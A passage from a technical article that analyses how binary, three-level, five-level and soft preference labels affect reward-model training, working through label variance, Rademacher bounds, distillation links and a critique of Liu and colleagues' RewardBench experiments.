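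Going from two levels to three therefore adds detail to the labels and also removes those that contradict the gold model. If proxies do better with three levels, either change or both could be the cause. Comparing three levels with five avoids this problem because neither scale produces labels that contradict the gold model.

A binary label contradicts the gold model with probability 1 − p, which is half the probability of a tie on the three-level scale. If about half the three-level labels are ties, about a quarter of the binary labels for the same pairs contradict the gold model. This happens to match the 25% flip rate in AlpacaFarm, although here the errors fall mostly on close pairs.

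Unbiased labels can still contradict the oracle scores. Suppose two simulated annotators each give a binary label and researchers average the two. The result is 1 if both prefer the first response, 0 if both prefer the second, and 0.5 if they disagree. These labels also have three levels and average 0.679, but about one in ten favours the lower-scoring response.

| Unbiased rule | Label 1 | Label 0.5 | Label 0 | Average |
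|---|---|---|---|---|
| One binary label | 67.9% | None | 32.1% | 0.679 |
| Average of two binary labels | 46.1% | 43.6% | 10.3% | 0.679 |
| Draw between neighbouring levels | 35.8% | 64.2% | None | 0.679 |

These are three members of a larger family. If t is the share of ties, any unbiased rule with the labels 0, 0.5 and 1 must give them these probabilities:

P(label = 1) = p − t/2

P(label = 0.5) = t

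P(label = 0) = 1 − p − t/2

The share of ties can range from zero to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. With no ties, the rule is ordinary binary sampling. Liu and colleagues' rule uses the maximum, so its labels never contradict the oracle's preference.

A scale without a tie can also produce contradictions, even with more than three levels. With levels at 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, the example pair lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The drawing rule would choose 0.25, the label that favours the lower-scoring response, about 14% of the time. Llama 2's annotators used a scale of this kind.

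Researchers could use these alternatives to separate the effect of label detail from the effect of contradictory labels. Averaging four binary labels gives five levels, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For the example pair, the average of four labels favours the lower-scoring response 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the average of two. On such pairs, the training data for proxies trained on the two kinds of average would therefore differ in detail but contain nearly the same share of contradictions. For a comparison with binary labels, researchers could vary t and measure how much accuracy changes as contradictions become rarer.

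People using a graded scale contradict each other, as HelpSteer2's annotators did, though those annotators had no tie option and some might have used one. But a three-level scale on which nobody prefers the less popular response assumes that everyone in the minority would call the pair a tie. In the example, this means that the 32% of people who favour the second response on a binary question would all switch to a tie once it became available, as would an equal number of those who favour the first.

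## Why finer labels should help in theory

The theoretical case for graded labels does not require annotators to draw at random between neighbouring levels. Liu and colleagues assume only marginal unbiasedness. With Z for a label on any scale and p for the share of the population that prefers the first response, this means:

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = p

The average runs over annotators, so individuals can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out.

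### What the assumption asks of annotators

With two levels, the assumption is almost true by definition. When a randomly chosen annotator has to pick one of two responses, the chance that they pick the first is the share of people who prefer it.

With more than two levels, the assumption that the average label equals p can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose everyone mildly prefers the first response. Then p is 1, because everyone would choose it on a two-way question. But if they all answer "slightly better" and researchers enter that as 0.75, the average label is 0.75.

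The proposed instruction, that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, would close this gap by asking annotators to estimate how many other people prefer a response instead of reporting how strongly they prefer it themselves. An annotator who had only a mild preference but expected everyone to share it would have to answer "better".

This also brings the task closer to the competition Galton studied, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's working papers and found that he had miscopied both the median guess and the ox's weight, which he published as 1,207 and 1,198 pounds. The median of the 787 usable entries was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197.

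The mean is the right way to combine binary preference labels, although Galton preferred the median for combining estimates, on the democratic principle of "one vote one value". If 67.9% of people prefer the first response, the mean of many binary labels is about 0.679, while the median is 1.

The contest is encouraging but limited evidence for the assumption. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would have a standard error of about 2 pounds. An exact match therefore took some luck. The competitors also included butchers and farmers who knew cattle, while annotators have much less practice at guessing what share of the population would agree with them.

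### The same expected loss on every scale

With unlimited data, unbiased labels lead a proxy to the same rewards on every scale, so finer labels can help only when data are limited. This follows from rewriting the cross-entropy loss in terms of d, the difference between the two scores that the proxy gives:

loss = ln(1 + e^d) − z · d

The label z appears only once, multiplied by d, so the loss is linear in the label. To average the loss over random labels, it is enough to replace z with its average:

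expected loss = ln(1 + e^d) − p · d

The table checks this for the pair from the previous section, with p = 0.679, and a proxy whose scores differ by 1.

| Scale | Probability of each label × its loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.679 × 0.313 + 0.321 × 1.313 | 0.634 |
| Three levels | 0.358 × 0.313 + 0.642 × 0.813 | 0.634 |
| Five levels | 0.597 × 0.513 + 0.403 × 0.813 | 0.634 |
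| Soft label | 1 × 0.634 | 0.634 |

The agreement holds for every value of d, so the same reward model minimizes the expected loss on all four scales. This argument does not apply to Llama 2's margins or HelpSteer2's weights. Those methods vary the loss with the grade, so changing the scale could change what a proxy learns even from unlimited data.

### The variance of a label

The labels do differ in how far they scatter around p. When the rule draws between a lower level a and an upper level b, the label misses p by b − p with probability (p − a)/(b − a), and by p − a with probability (b − p)/(b − a). Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the variance:

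Var(Z) = (b − p)(p − a)

For the example pair, the label's variance is 0.321 × 0.679 = 0.218 with two levels, 0.321 × 0.179 = 0.057 with three, 0.121 × 0.179 = 0.022 with five, and zero with a soft label.

| Oracle probability | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.679 | 0.218 | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0 |
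| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

Adding a tie helps most on close pairs. It removes all the variance at p = 0.5, but only about half of the already small variance for very one-sided pairs. The two extra levels of the five-level scale help most near p = 0.2 and p = 0.8.

The label's variance carries over to training because the slope of the loss, σ(d) − z, varies exactly as much as the label z does. If the proxy already gives the example pair the ideal score difference of 0.75, a binary label still produces a slope of −0.321 or 0.679, and training moves the scores away from that ideal. With five levels, the slope is only −0.121 or 0.179.

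One five-level label for this pair is about as precise as the average of ten independent binary labels. A dataset with ten times as many binary-labeled pairs could still be more useful than one with five-level labels, because the extra pairs would also add new prompts and responses.

### Other unbiased ways to label a pair

Drawing between the two neighbouring levels is only one way to satisfy the assumption. Every unbiased rule is equivalent to a two-stage draw. The first stage picks two levels, one on each side of p, and the second picks one of them with probabilities that make the mean p. If p is itself a level, the first stage can also pick that level alone. For example, averaging two binary labels is equivalent to drawing between 0 and 1 for 32.1% of labels and between 0.5 and 1 for the other 67.9%.

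The five-level scale offers six combinations for the example pair, with these variances:

| Lower level | Upper level 0.8 | Upper level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.057 |

Extra levels reduce noise only if people choose the ones close to p. A mixture of combinations has the average of their variances, so an unbiased five-level label can have any variance from 0.022, when it is drawn from the levels just below and above p, to 0.218. If annotators disagreed so widely that they answered only 0.2 or 1, their five-level labels could still be unbiased but would be nearly three times as noisy as the three-level labels in the simulation.

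### Turning a fine label into a coarse one

To compare scales in general, Liu and colleagues use a relation they call hierarchical expectation. It holds when a further random draw can turn each fine label into a coarse label that, on average, equals the fine one.

A five-level label becomes a three-level one as follows:

- 0.8 becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4.
- 0.2 becomes 0 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4.
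- 0, 0.5 and 1 stay as they are.

For the example pair, the five-level label is 0.8 in 59.7% of draws. If 60% of those labels become 1 and all other labels become ties, the label is 1 in 35.8% of draws and a tie in the rest. These are exactly the three-level rule's probabilities. Tossing a coin to change each tie to 0 or 1 then gives the binary rule, under which the label is 1 in 35.8% + 32.1% = 67.9% of draws.

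Each step from a finer label to a coarser one keeps the average and adds noise. By the law of total variance, the coarse label's variance is the fine label's variance plus the average variance of the extra draw. This gives 0.022 + 0.597 × 0.06 = 0.057 for the step from five levels to three, and 0.057 + 0.642 × 0.25 = 0.218 for the step from three to two. Because a coarse label is a fine label with extra noise, anyone who has the fine label can produce the coarse one without asking the annotator again.

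### Rademacher complexity

Liu and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to connect lower variance in the labels to the trained reward model, because lower variance alone establishes nothing about that model. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can match random noise. Here the set contains every reward model that training could produce.

To calculate it, toss a fair coin for each training pair and write down +1 or −1. Then look for the reward model whose losses best follow the tosses, with high losses on pairs marked +1 and low losses on pairs marked −1. The complexity R is the quality of the best match, averaged over the tosses and the training data:

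R = E[ max over reward models of (1/n) Σ εᵢ · lossᵢ ]

Here n is the number of pairs and εᵢ is the toss for pair i. Because the formula uses losses, R depends on the labels as well as the models.

A set of models that matches noise easily can also reach a low training loss by luck. A standard result limits the damage when losses are bounded. With high probability, every reward model in the set satisfies:

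expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R + a term that shrinks as n grows

An example with one training pair and two candidate reward models shows how labels affect R. One candidate gives both responses the same score, and the other scores the first response higher by 2. The best match is the candidate with the larger loss if the toss is +1, and the one with the smaller loss if it is −1. On average, the match equals half the gap between the two losses.

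| Label | Loss with equal scores | Loss with a difference of 2 | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.72 |

Weighting the last column by the example pair's label probabilities gives R = 0.42 for two levels, 0.24 for three, 0.14 for five, and 0.04 for the soft label 0.679.

### The proof

The theorem states that if a coarse label comes from a fine one by the kind of extra draw described above, R is never larger for the fine labels than for the coarse ones. The proof takes four steps:

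1. Fix the pairs and the coin tosses. For any one reward model, the sum in the formula for R is a linear function of the labels, because the loss is linear in each label.
2. The best match is the maximum of many such functions, one for each reward model. A maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that its graph can bend upwards but never downwards.
3. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function, averaged over random inputs, is at least as large as its value at the average input. The extra draw replaces each fine label with random coarse labels that average to it. On average, then, the best match with coarse labels is at least as large as the best match with the fine ones.
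4. Average over the pairs, the tosses and the fine labels. The inequality survives, and the two sides are now the two complexities.

In the example, a label of 0.8 gives a match of 0.08. Redrawing it as 1 with probability 0.6 or 0.5 with probability 0.4 gives an average match of 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.26.

### Why the theorem does not guarantee better accuracy

The theorem ranks label types by one term of an upper bound, and the ranking allows ties. For example, if the two candidates had score differences of 1 and −1, R would be 0.50 with binary labels and 0.18 with three-level, five-level and soft labels.

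The training loss in the bound also changes with the scale. This matters because *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual reading of such bounds as lower complexity giving a better guarantee for a fixed training performance. On many pairs like the example, a reward model flexible enough to fit every label separately could bring its training loss close to 0 with binary labels, but no lower than 0.44 with three levels, 0.58 with five and 0.63 with soft labels. The lowest expected loss any reward model can reach is also 0.63. Finer labels thus make the training loss a more reliable guide to performance, which is useful but doesn't mean the reward model is better.

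For large neural networks, the bound may be too loose to be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recounts experiments in which deep networks learned randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, and concludes that simple Rademacher explanations are usually too weak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise argues that the bound gives no useful information once a set of models can fit random noise. Knowing which of two such bounds is smaller then reveals little about the actual error. The variance calculation is a stronger reason to expect finer labels to help, since it describes the noise in each training step and does not rely on the bound.

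Even if a proxy's expected loss fell, its pairwise accuracy might not rise, because its predicted probabilities can move closer to the oracle's without changing how it ranks any pair.

Some scales cannot be ranked against each other, because no extra random draw can turn the labels of either scale into those of the other for every pair of responses. One example is a three-level scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a four-level scale of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. For an evenly balanced pair, the three-level label is always a tie and has no variance, while the four-level label has a variance of 0.0625. At p = 0.75, the three-level label has a variance of 0.0625 and the four-level label has none. Four levels without a tie could therefore do better or worse than three levels with one, depending on how many pairs are close.

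### When annotators are biased

People use grading scales in different ways. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, a simulation study of questionnaires, describes respondents who favour the ends of a scale whatever the question and others who favour the middle. Earlier research found that favouring the middle can pull scores towards it, especially when the true score is far from it.

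If annotators never use the ends of a five-level scale, their average label cannot exceed 0.8, even for a pair on which 95% of people prefer the first response. A proxy would learn a score difference of at most 1.39 from such pairs instead of 2.94, and more data would not correct this. The preferred response would still score higher, so the bias could distort the size of the rewards without changing pairwise accuracy.

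The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours*, participants rated how dense, flexible or wobbly animated materials looked. The researchers checked whether participants had avoided the ends of the scale, but found that the ratings clustered at the ends.

A small bias can still be worth accepting when data are scarce. Suppose five-level labels for the example pair average 0.05 too low but keep a variance of 0.022. The average of n such labels has an expected squared error of 0.0025 + 0.022/n, compared with 0.218/n for unbiased binary labels. The graded labels have the lower expected error only while n is below about 78. In a reward model, n would correspond loosely to the number of pairs similar enough that a label on one helps predict the others.

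Learned thresholds also offer a defence against shifted grades. Even when *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted every human grade by one level, the model's RewardBench score stayed close to its original 0.843. The paper attributes this to the thresholds adjusting to the shift.

A simulation that draws unbiased labels from a gold model cannot test whether people's graded labels are unbiased, because it assumes they are. Testing this would require asking some people to choose the better response in each pair and others to grade their preference on the same pairs, then comparing the share who chose a given response with the average grade.

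### The link to knowledge distillation

Soft labels are the limit of ever finer scales, and training on them resembles knowledge distillation, where a smaller student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities for the possible answers instead of from hard labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that their complexity result may also be useful for distillation, where researchers had already studied the same reduction in variance.

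*A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon et al., 2021) considers a perfect teacher that supplies the true probability of each class. Its labels lower the variance of the student's training objective without changing its average. A real teacher only estimates those probabilities, so the student gains lower variance but takes on the teacher's bias. By this criterion, a good teacher must give accurate probabilities, so a gold reward model that ranks responses well but is overconfident would make a poor one.

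*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this analysis does not explain why a lower-variance objective should raise the student's accuracy. The complexity theorem does not explain why accuracy should improve either.

Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, compared training a student model on hard labels with training it on the true probabilities. Under their assumptions, which include that the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, both lead to the same best student. With hard labels, the student keeps moving around that optimum, because individual labels still produce updates that push it away. With the true probabilities, every update is zero at the optimum, so training settles there.

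They also modelled an imperfect teacher by adding random errors that average to zero. Such a teacher helps only if its errors add less noise than hard labels do. For the example pair, a hard label has a variance of 0.218, so the teacher's typical error would have to be below 0.47, or below 0.15 to beat a five-level label. Errors that always point the same way are more harmful because they do not cancel out over many pairs.

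In experiments on sorting images into 100 classes, Morad and colleagues made some teachers' probabilities more reliable by averaging predictions over many random variations of the network's weights. One version of this method made every teacher slightly less accurate, but the students improved in 11 of the 12 teacher–student combinations. In one combination, the teacher's accuracy fell from 70.97% to 70.45% while the student's rose from 70.80% to 71.80%. This supports the view that a teacher's probabilities matter separately from its accuracy, although the experiments involved images, not preferences.

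Distillation research also offers a remedy when a teacher labels its own training data. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that corrects the loss for the teacher's bias and uses cross-fitting, in which the teacher labels only examples it did not train on. The gold model of Liu and colleagues labelled pairs from the collection it had trained on. In their experiment this creates no bias, because the gold model's probabilities are correct by definition, which gives soft labels an advantage that no real teacher could match. If the aim were to predict people's preferences, those probabilities would only be estimates, and the proxies would inherit their errors.

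## What the graded-label experiment measured and found

Liu and colleagues trained the same proxy reward models on four kinds of label for the same response pairs: the oracle probability itself, five-level labels, three-level labels and binary labels. Their theory explains why finer labels are less noisy but does not predict how much they should improve a proxy's accuracy. Training the Llama-based proxy on oracle probabilities instead of binary labels raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on an outside benchmark. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, its accuracy varied by only half a point across the label types.

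### The training pairs

The dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, has 77,016 pairs. In each of five runs, the researchers held out a fresh set of 1,024 pairs for testing and left 75,992 for training. They built one proxy from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) and another from Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). The gold model has 27 billion parameters and is also from the Gemma 2 family, so the Gemma proxy is more likely than the Llama proxy to share its errors.

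*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes where the pairs came from. The counts below are for the first version of the dataset, which had 81,973 pairs.

| Source | Pairs | Who or what labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

People labelled only 17% of these pairs. Magpie supplied 73%, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in those pairs. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. Skywork kept the Magpie pairs with the highest average scores and favoured mathematics and coding, so half of the Magpie pairs it kept are mathematical.

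Most of the dataset therefore compares the best of five responses with the worst, so its pairs should be easier to judge than those in a typical preference dataset. This may be one reason all the Llama proxies averaged above 93% on held-out pairs. It may also have widened the gold model's score differences, which Liu and colleagues had to shrink by raising the temperature.

At the chosen temperature, about a quarter of the binary labels, or roughly 19,000 in each training set, favoured the response with the lower gold score. The other three kinds of label never did.

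Some of the disadvantage of binary labels may also come from training settings (hyperparameters) that did not suit them. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by the in-distribution cross-entropy with oracle labels. Noisy labels often need different settings, such as a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data.

### In-distribution accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is pairwise accuracy on the 1,024 held-out pairs. The preferred response in each pair could be the one with the higher gold score, or the one chosen by a random draw using the oracle probability. Under the second definition, even the gold model cannot score 100%, because it cannot predict the random draws.

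The Llama proxies averaged between 93.3 and 93.8% accuracy, which is too high for this test to have used sampled binary labels. About half of the three-level labels were ties, which implies an average oracle probability of about 0.75. Against sampled binary labels, the gold model would therefore have an expected accuracy of about 75%, and no proxy could have a higher expected accuracy. Chance would typically move a result on 1,024 pairs by only a percentage point or two.

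The test almost certainly used the direction of the oracle probability, for which the ceiling is 100%. Liu and colleagues recorded the chosen response first in every pair, with an oracle probability of at least 0.5. In-distribution accuracy then amounts to:

accuracy = (number of held-out pairs with r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂)) / 1,024

This measure counts every reversal equally. If a proxy corrects its ranking of a pair whose oracle probability is 0.55, the pair changes from wrong to right, but the share of the simulated population that agrees with the proxy rises only from 45% to 55%.

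### Out-of-distribution accuracy on RewardBench

Liu and colleagues used RewardBench for pairs from a different source. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built it from pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a factual error in the other (*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). They wanted to avoid the limits of older test sets, where disagreement between annotators keeps accuracy below about 60 to 70%.

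| Category | Pairs | What a reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Prefer a thorough, correct reply to a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Cope with trick questions and with polished replies that miss the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Prefer refusals of dangerous requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Prefer correct mathematics and code to faulty versions |

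The four categories count equally in the overall score, although Reasoning has four times as many pairs as Chat. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs and the 984 code pairs each contribute half. One Chat pair therefore has about 5.5 times the weight of one code pair. The benchmark's design also includes a fifth section of older preference test sets, which has half the weight of the others because its labels are noisier.

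The correct answers on RewardBench do not come from the gold model, so a proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would only match its score, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports as 94.3%. A proxy could in principle score higher, but only by disagreeing with the gold model that supplied its labels.

### Oracle cross-entropy

The third measure takes account of how confident a proxy is. It is the usual cross-entropy loss with the oracle probability p as the label. With q for the proxy's predicted probability, the figure for one pair is:

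cross-entropy = −p · ln(q) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

The reported figure is the average over the test pairs. The table uses the example pair with p = 0.679 to show how the measure can disagree with accuracy.

| Proxy's score difference | Predicted probability | Cross-entropy | Correct ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.679 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.68 | Yes |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.71 | No |
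| 5 | 0.993 | 1.61 | Yes |

A proxy whose reward difference is 5 ranks the pair correctly, but its cross-entropy is more than twice that of a proxy that narrowly misranks the pair.

Even a perfect prediction leaves a cross-entropy of 0.63, because the formula splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) = −p · ln(p) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The entropy H(p) is the oracle's uncertainty about which response a random member of the simulated population would choose. The second part is the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the proxy's, and it is the only part that better training can reduce.

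The minimum cross-entropy for a whole test set is its average entropy. If the average oracle probability is 0.75, that minimum must lie between 0.35 and 0.56. It is 0.56 if every pair has a probability of 0.75, and 0.35 if half the pairs are evenly balanced and the other half are certain. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the minimum is 0.50. A proxy that always predicts 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so even a large improvement in a proxy can look small on this measure.

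### Results for the four label types

The table gives the Llama proxy's average accuracy on RewardBench, next to the variance of each kind of label for the example pair.

| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy | Label variance at p = 0.679 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle probability | 81.9% | 0 |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 0.022 |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 0.057 |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 0.218 |

Accuracy rose with each finer scale, as the theory suggests it should. Replacing binary labels with oracle probabilities removed 22% of the proxy's errors. Adding a tie to the binary scale raised accuracy by 3.5 points, two-thirds of the total gain, and the two remaining steps added 0.8 and 0.9 points. The tie accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in label variance. But it also eliminates labels that contradict the gold model, so these results cannot show how much of the 3.5-point gain comes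 from finer detail.

The differences on held-out pairs are much less convincing. An accuracy of 93.5% on 1,024 pairs has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or 0.3 when averaged over five separate holdouts. The half-point range across the four label types is about five pairs per holdout. Some of the noise would cancel if all four proxies in a run were tested on the same holdout, but the range is still too small to support a firm ranking.

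Because RewardBench has a limited number of test pairs, a score of about 80% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The advantage of three levels over two is about four times that error. The two smaller steps are about the same size as the error, so they might not reappear on a new set of similar questions, even if they were consistent between runs on this set. With the Gemma proxy, three- and five-level labels gave nearly equal results, which is another reason to doubt that "slightly better" adds much once annotators can record a tie.

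Label noise may have mattered less on the held-out pairs because the training set contained many similar pairs, so random errors could average out. RewardBench includes kinds of comparison that are rarer in the training data, and a proxy's accuracy on these may depend on far fewer labels. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but training on smaller subsets would. If the explanation is right, finer labels should then make a clear difference on the held-out pairs too.

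### The same comparison with a hinge loss

Liu and colleagues replicated the comparison on the Llama proxy with a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches a fixed margin. With their margin of 2, a label z and a score difference d, the loss is:

loss = z · max(0, 2 − d) + (1 − z) · max(0, 2 + d)

With unlimited data, a proxy trained this way learns only the direction of a preference. The expected loss is lowest at a score difference of 2 whether the oracle probability is 0.6 or 0.9. A tie has no effect on the scores as long as they are less than 2 apart, because the two halves of the loss cancel.

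This makes the replication a useful check on the theory. Under the hinge loss, graded labels can help only by making the direction of each preference less noisy, whereas under cross-entropy they could also help by teaching the proxy how strong each preference is. However, the test did not include the Gemma proxy, and the binary labels still had the added disadvantage of contradicting the gold model.

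### Varying the share of ties

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties from 0 to 100%. They needed enough ties to fill one training set and enough untied pairs to fill another. With about 76,000 pairs available, ties had to make up between 43 and 57% of the three-level labels, so they chose a temperature that made about half of the labels ties.

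Training only on ties failed because nothing in the data showed which response was better. Including some ties improved the proxies, but the best share differed between Llama and Gemma, so the experiment doesn't identify a proportion that developers should aim for.

This is a demanding test because the total number of pairs was fixed, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. A developer who has already collected both kinds could train on all of them. The result also goes further than Chen and colleagues' earlier work on direct preference optimization, which found that tied pairs did no harm when the loss allowed for ties.

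However, changing the share of ties changes the average label as well as the amount of information in the labels. The average label matches the oracle probability only when ties make up half of the set, as they do in the three-level labels overall. The table shows the effect on pairs with an oracle probability of 0.75, assuming the researchers drew the tied and untied pairs at random from those available.

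| Share of ties in the training set | Average label | Score difference with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | None: the loss keeps falling as the difference grows |
| 25% | 0.875 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

A larger share of ties brings the rewards closer together. As long as that share is below 100%, the preferred response still gets the higher score, so with unlimited data the ranking would be the same.

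A training set with more ties also contains more pairs of closely matched responses, because these pairs are more likely to be labeled ties. A pair with an oracle probability of 0.679 gets a tie 64% of the time, compared with 10% for a pair with a probability of 0.95. Such a training set may produce a better proxy because the labels are ties, or because the proxy trains on subtler comparisons. Researchers could separate these effects by fixing the pairs and changing only the labels.

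### High accuracy with a very high cross-entropy

One result from the tie experiment shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the size of the rewards. With no ties in its training data, the Gemma proxy had an in-distribution accuracy of 93.6% but a cross-entropy of 6.48. This is more than nine times the cross-entropy of a proxy that predicts 0.5 for every pair and so cannot rank responses at all.

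The likely cause is that there were no ties, so every label was 1 and training could keep widening the score differences. For a pair with an oracle probability of 0.75, a cross-entropy of 6.48 corresponds to a score difference of about 26 in the correct direction, whereas the ideal difference is 1.10.

Rescaling the scores by a constant, as the 2022 over-optimization study did, could remove much of this excess. Without that correction, the proxy's predicted probabilities would be useless, because they would be close to 0 or 1 for pairs on which a quarter of the simulated population disagreed.

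### Cross-entropies that are too low to compare

Several Llama proxies in the tie experiment had cross-entropies between 0.33 and 0.53, lower than any in the main comparison, although they trained on fewer than half as many pairs. Better learning cannot explain the lowest value, 0.33, because the minimum for test pairs with an average oracle probability of 0.75 is about 0.35, even if every pair is either evenly balanced or certain.

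The two experiments must therefore have differed in how they measured cross-entropy or in which pairs they used. Liu and colleagues kept the evaluation set fixed while varying the share of ties, and its pairs may have been clearer than those in the main comparison's holdouts. If the oracle probabilities were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, for instance, the minimum cross-entropy would be 0.50 over all pairs but 0.40 over those with untied labels.

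The tie experiment may instead have used hard labels as the targets for cross-entropy, which would make the minimum zero and a value of 0.33 unremarkable. Given Gemma's result, though, a clearer set of test pairs seems the better explanation. With hard labels that always favour the chosen response, almost all of a very confident proxy's cross-entropy comes from the pairs it ranks wrongly. Gemma ranked 6.4% of pairs wrongly, so its scores for the two responses in those pairs would have had to differ by about 100 on average to produce its cross-entropy. In either case, the cross-entropies in the tie experiment can be compared with each other but not with those in the main comparison.

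### The gold model's link to the benchmark

Liu and colleagues chose their gold model partly for its high rank on RewardBench, then used RewardBench as the outside test. This made it likely that a proxy that imitated the gold model more closely would score higher on the test. The rank was still a sensible reason to trust the model at the time, because RewardBench had become the standard benchmark for reward models. *Skywork-Reward* reports that the Skywork series held first and seventh place on it in October 2024.

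A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of test pairs on which a proxy agrees with the gold model, and g the gold model's own accuracy. If the proxy's departures from the gold model are unrelated to the gold model's errors, the proxy's expected accuracy is:

a · g + (1 − a) · (1 − g)

With g = 0.943, the Llama proxy's scores of 76.7 and 81.9% on RewardBench imply that it agrees with the gold model about 80 and 86% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports much lower scores for the same gold model on other tests, including 66.5% on JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions, and 63.6% on a test of real human preferences. With g = 0.636 and the same agreement, the proxy's accuracy would rise only from 58.2 to 59.8%, so a gain of 5.2 points on RewardBench could shrink to about 1.6 points on a test where the gold model is less reliable.

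All four kinds of label came from the same gold scores, so the choice of benchmark does not obviously favour one scale over another, but it affects how large the advantage of better imitation appears.

### Overlap in the training data

The first version of the Skywork dataset overlapped more directly with RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert) searched the dataset for prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt and listed 673 matches, including 233 in the mathematics subset. Most of the overlap came from prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated, and Lambert suspected that Meta had trained the model on some of the same questions.

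Version 0.2 of the dataset has 4,957 fewer pairs because Skywork removed overlapping material. Liu and colleagues used this version and the matching version of the gold model, so copied prompts are probably not the main reason for the RewardBench results.

The training data still resembles the benchmark. The WildGuardMix pairs favour refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which is also what the Safety category tests. Mathematics and code make up a large part of both collections. RewardBench is an outside source, but it tests many of the abilities that Skywork selected for, so gains might be smaller on less familiar conversations.

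The held-out pairs were new to the proxies but not to the gold model, whose scores on them may partly reflect memorized labels. Its scores would probably be less decisive on pairs outside its training data, so an experiment with such pairs might show a larger or smaller advantage for finer labels.

### Controls that would help

The 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues has only one version, and the abstract that Liu and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 reports the same two experimental findings without mentioning any further controls. Several additions would make the results easier to interpret:

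- **A second gold model, trained on different data.** Choosing another model from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard might not be enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Researchers could also use cross-fitting, with one gold model for each half of the Skywork collection.
- **Several temperatures.** The main comparison used only T = 20/3. At a lower temperature, the four label types would be more alike, so the 3.5-point gain from adding a tie would probably shrink. A range of temperatures would show how quickly this happens.
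- **Equal reversal rates.** Researchers could compare scales whose labels contradict the gold model equally often, for example by averaging two or four binary labels per pair. If most of the advantage disappeared, the main benefit of the three-level scale would be that it avoids reversed labels.
- **Separate tuning for each label type.** Binary labels would then have the training settings that suit them best. If the gap on RewardBench narrowed, part of the original difference came from tuning for oracle labels.
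- **An outside test chosen independently of the gold model.** RewardBench 2, on which the gold model scores 75.3%, is one candidate. The researchers would need to report the gold model's own score alongside those of the proxies, so that readers could see how much room its errors left for improvement.

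## Tests on preferences graded by people, 2024 to 2026

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, soft labels raised a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench by 5.2 points over binary labels. Experiments with human grades have found smaller gains, which depended heavily on how the researchers used the grades. Human grades are difficult to use partly because nobody knows exactly what an annotator means by "slightly better".

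### What preference strength added on HelpSteer2

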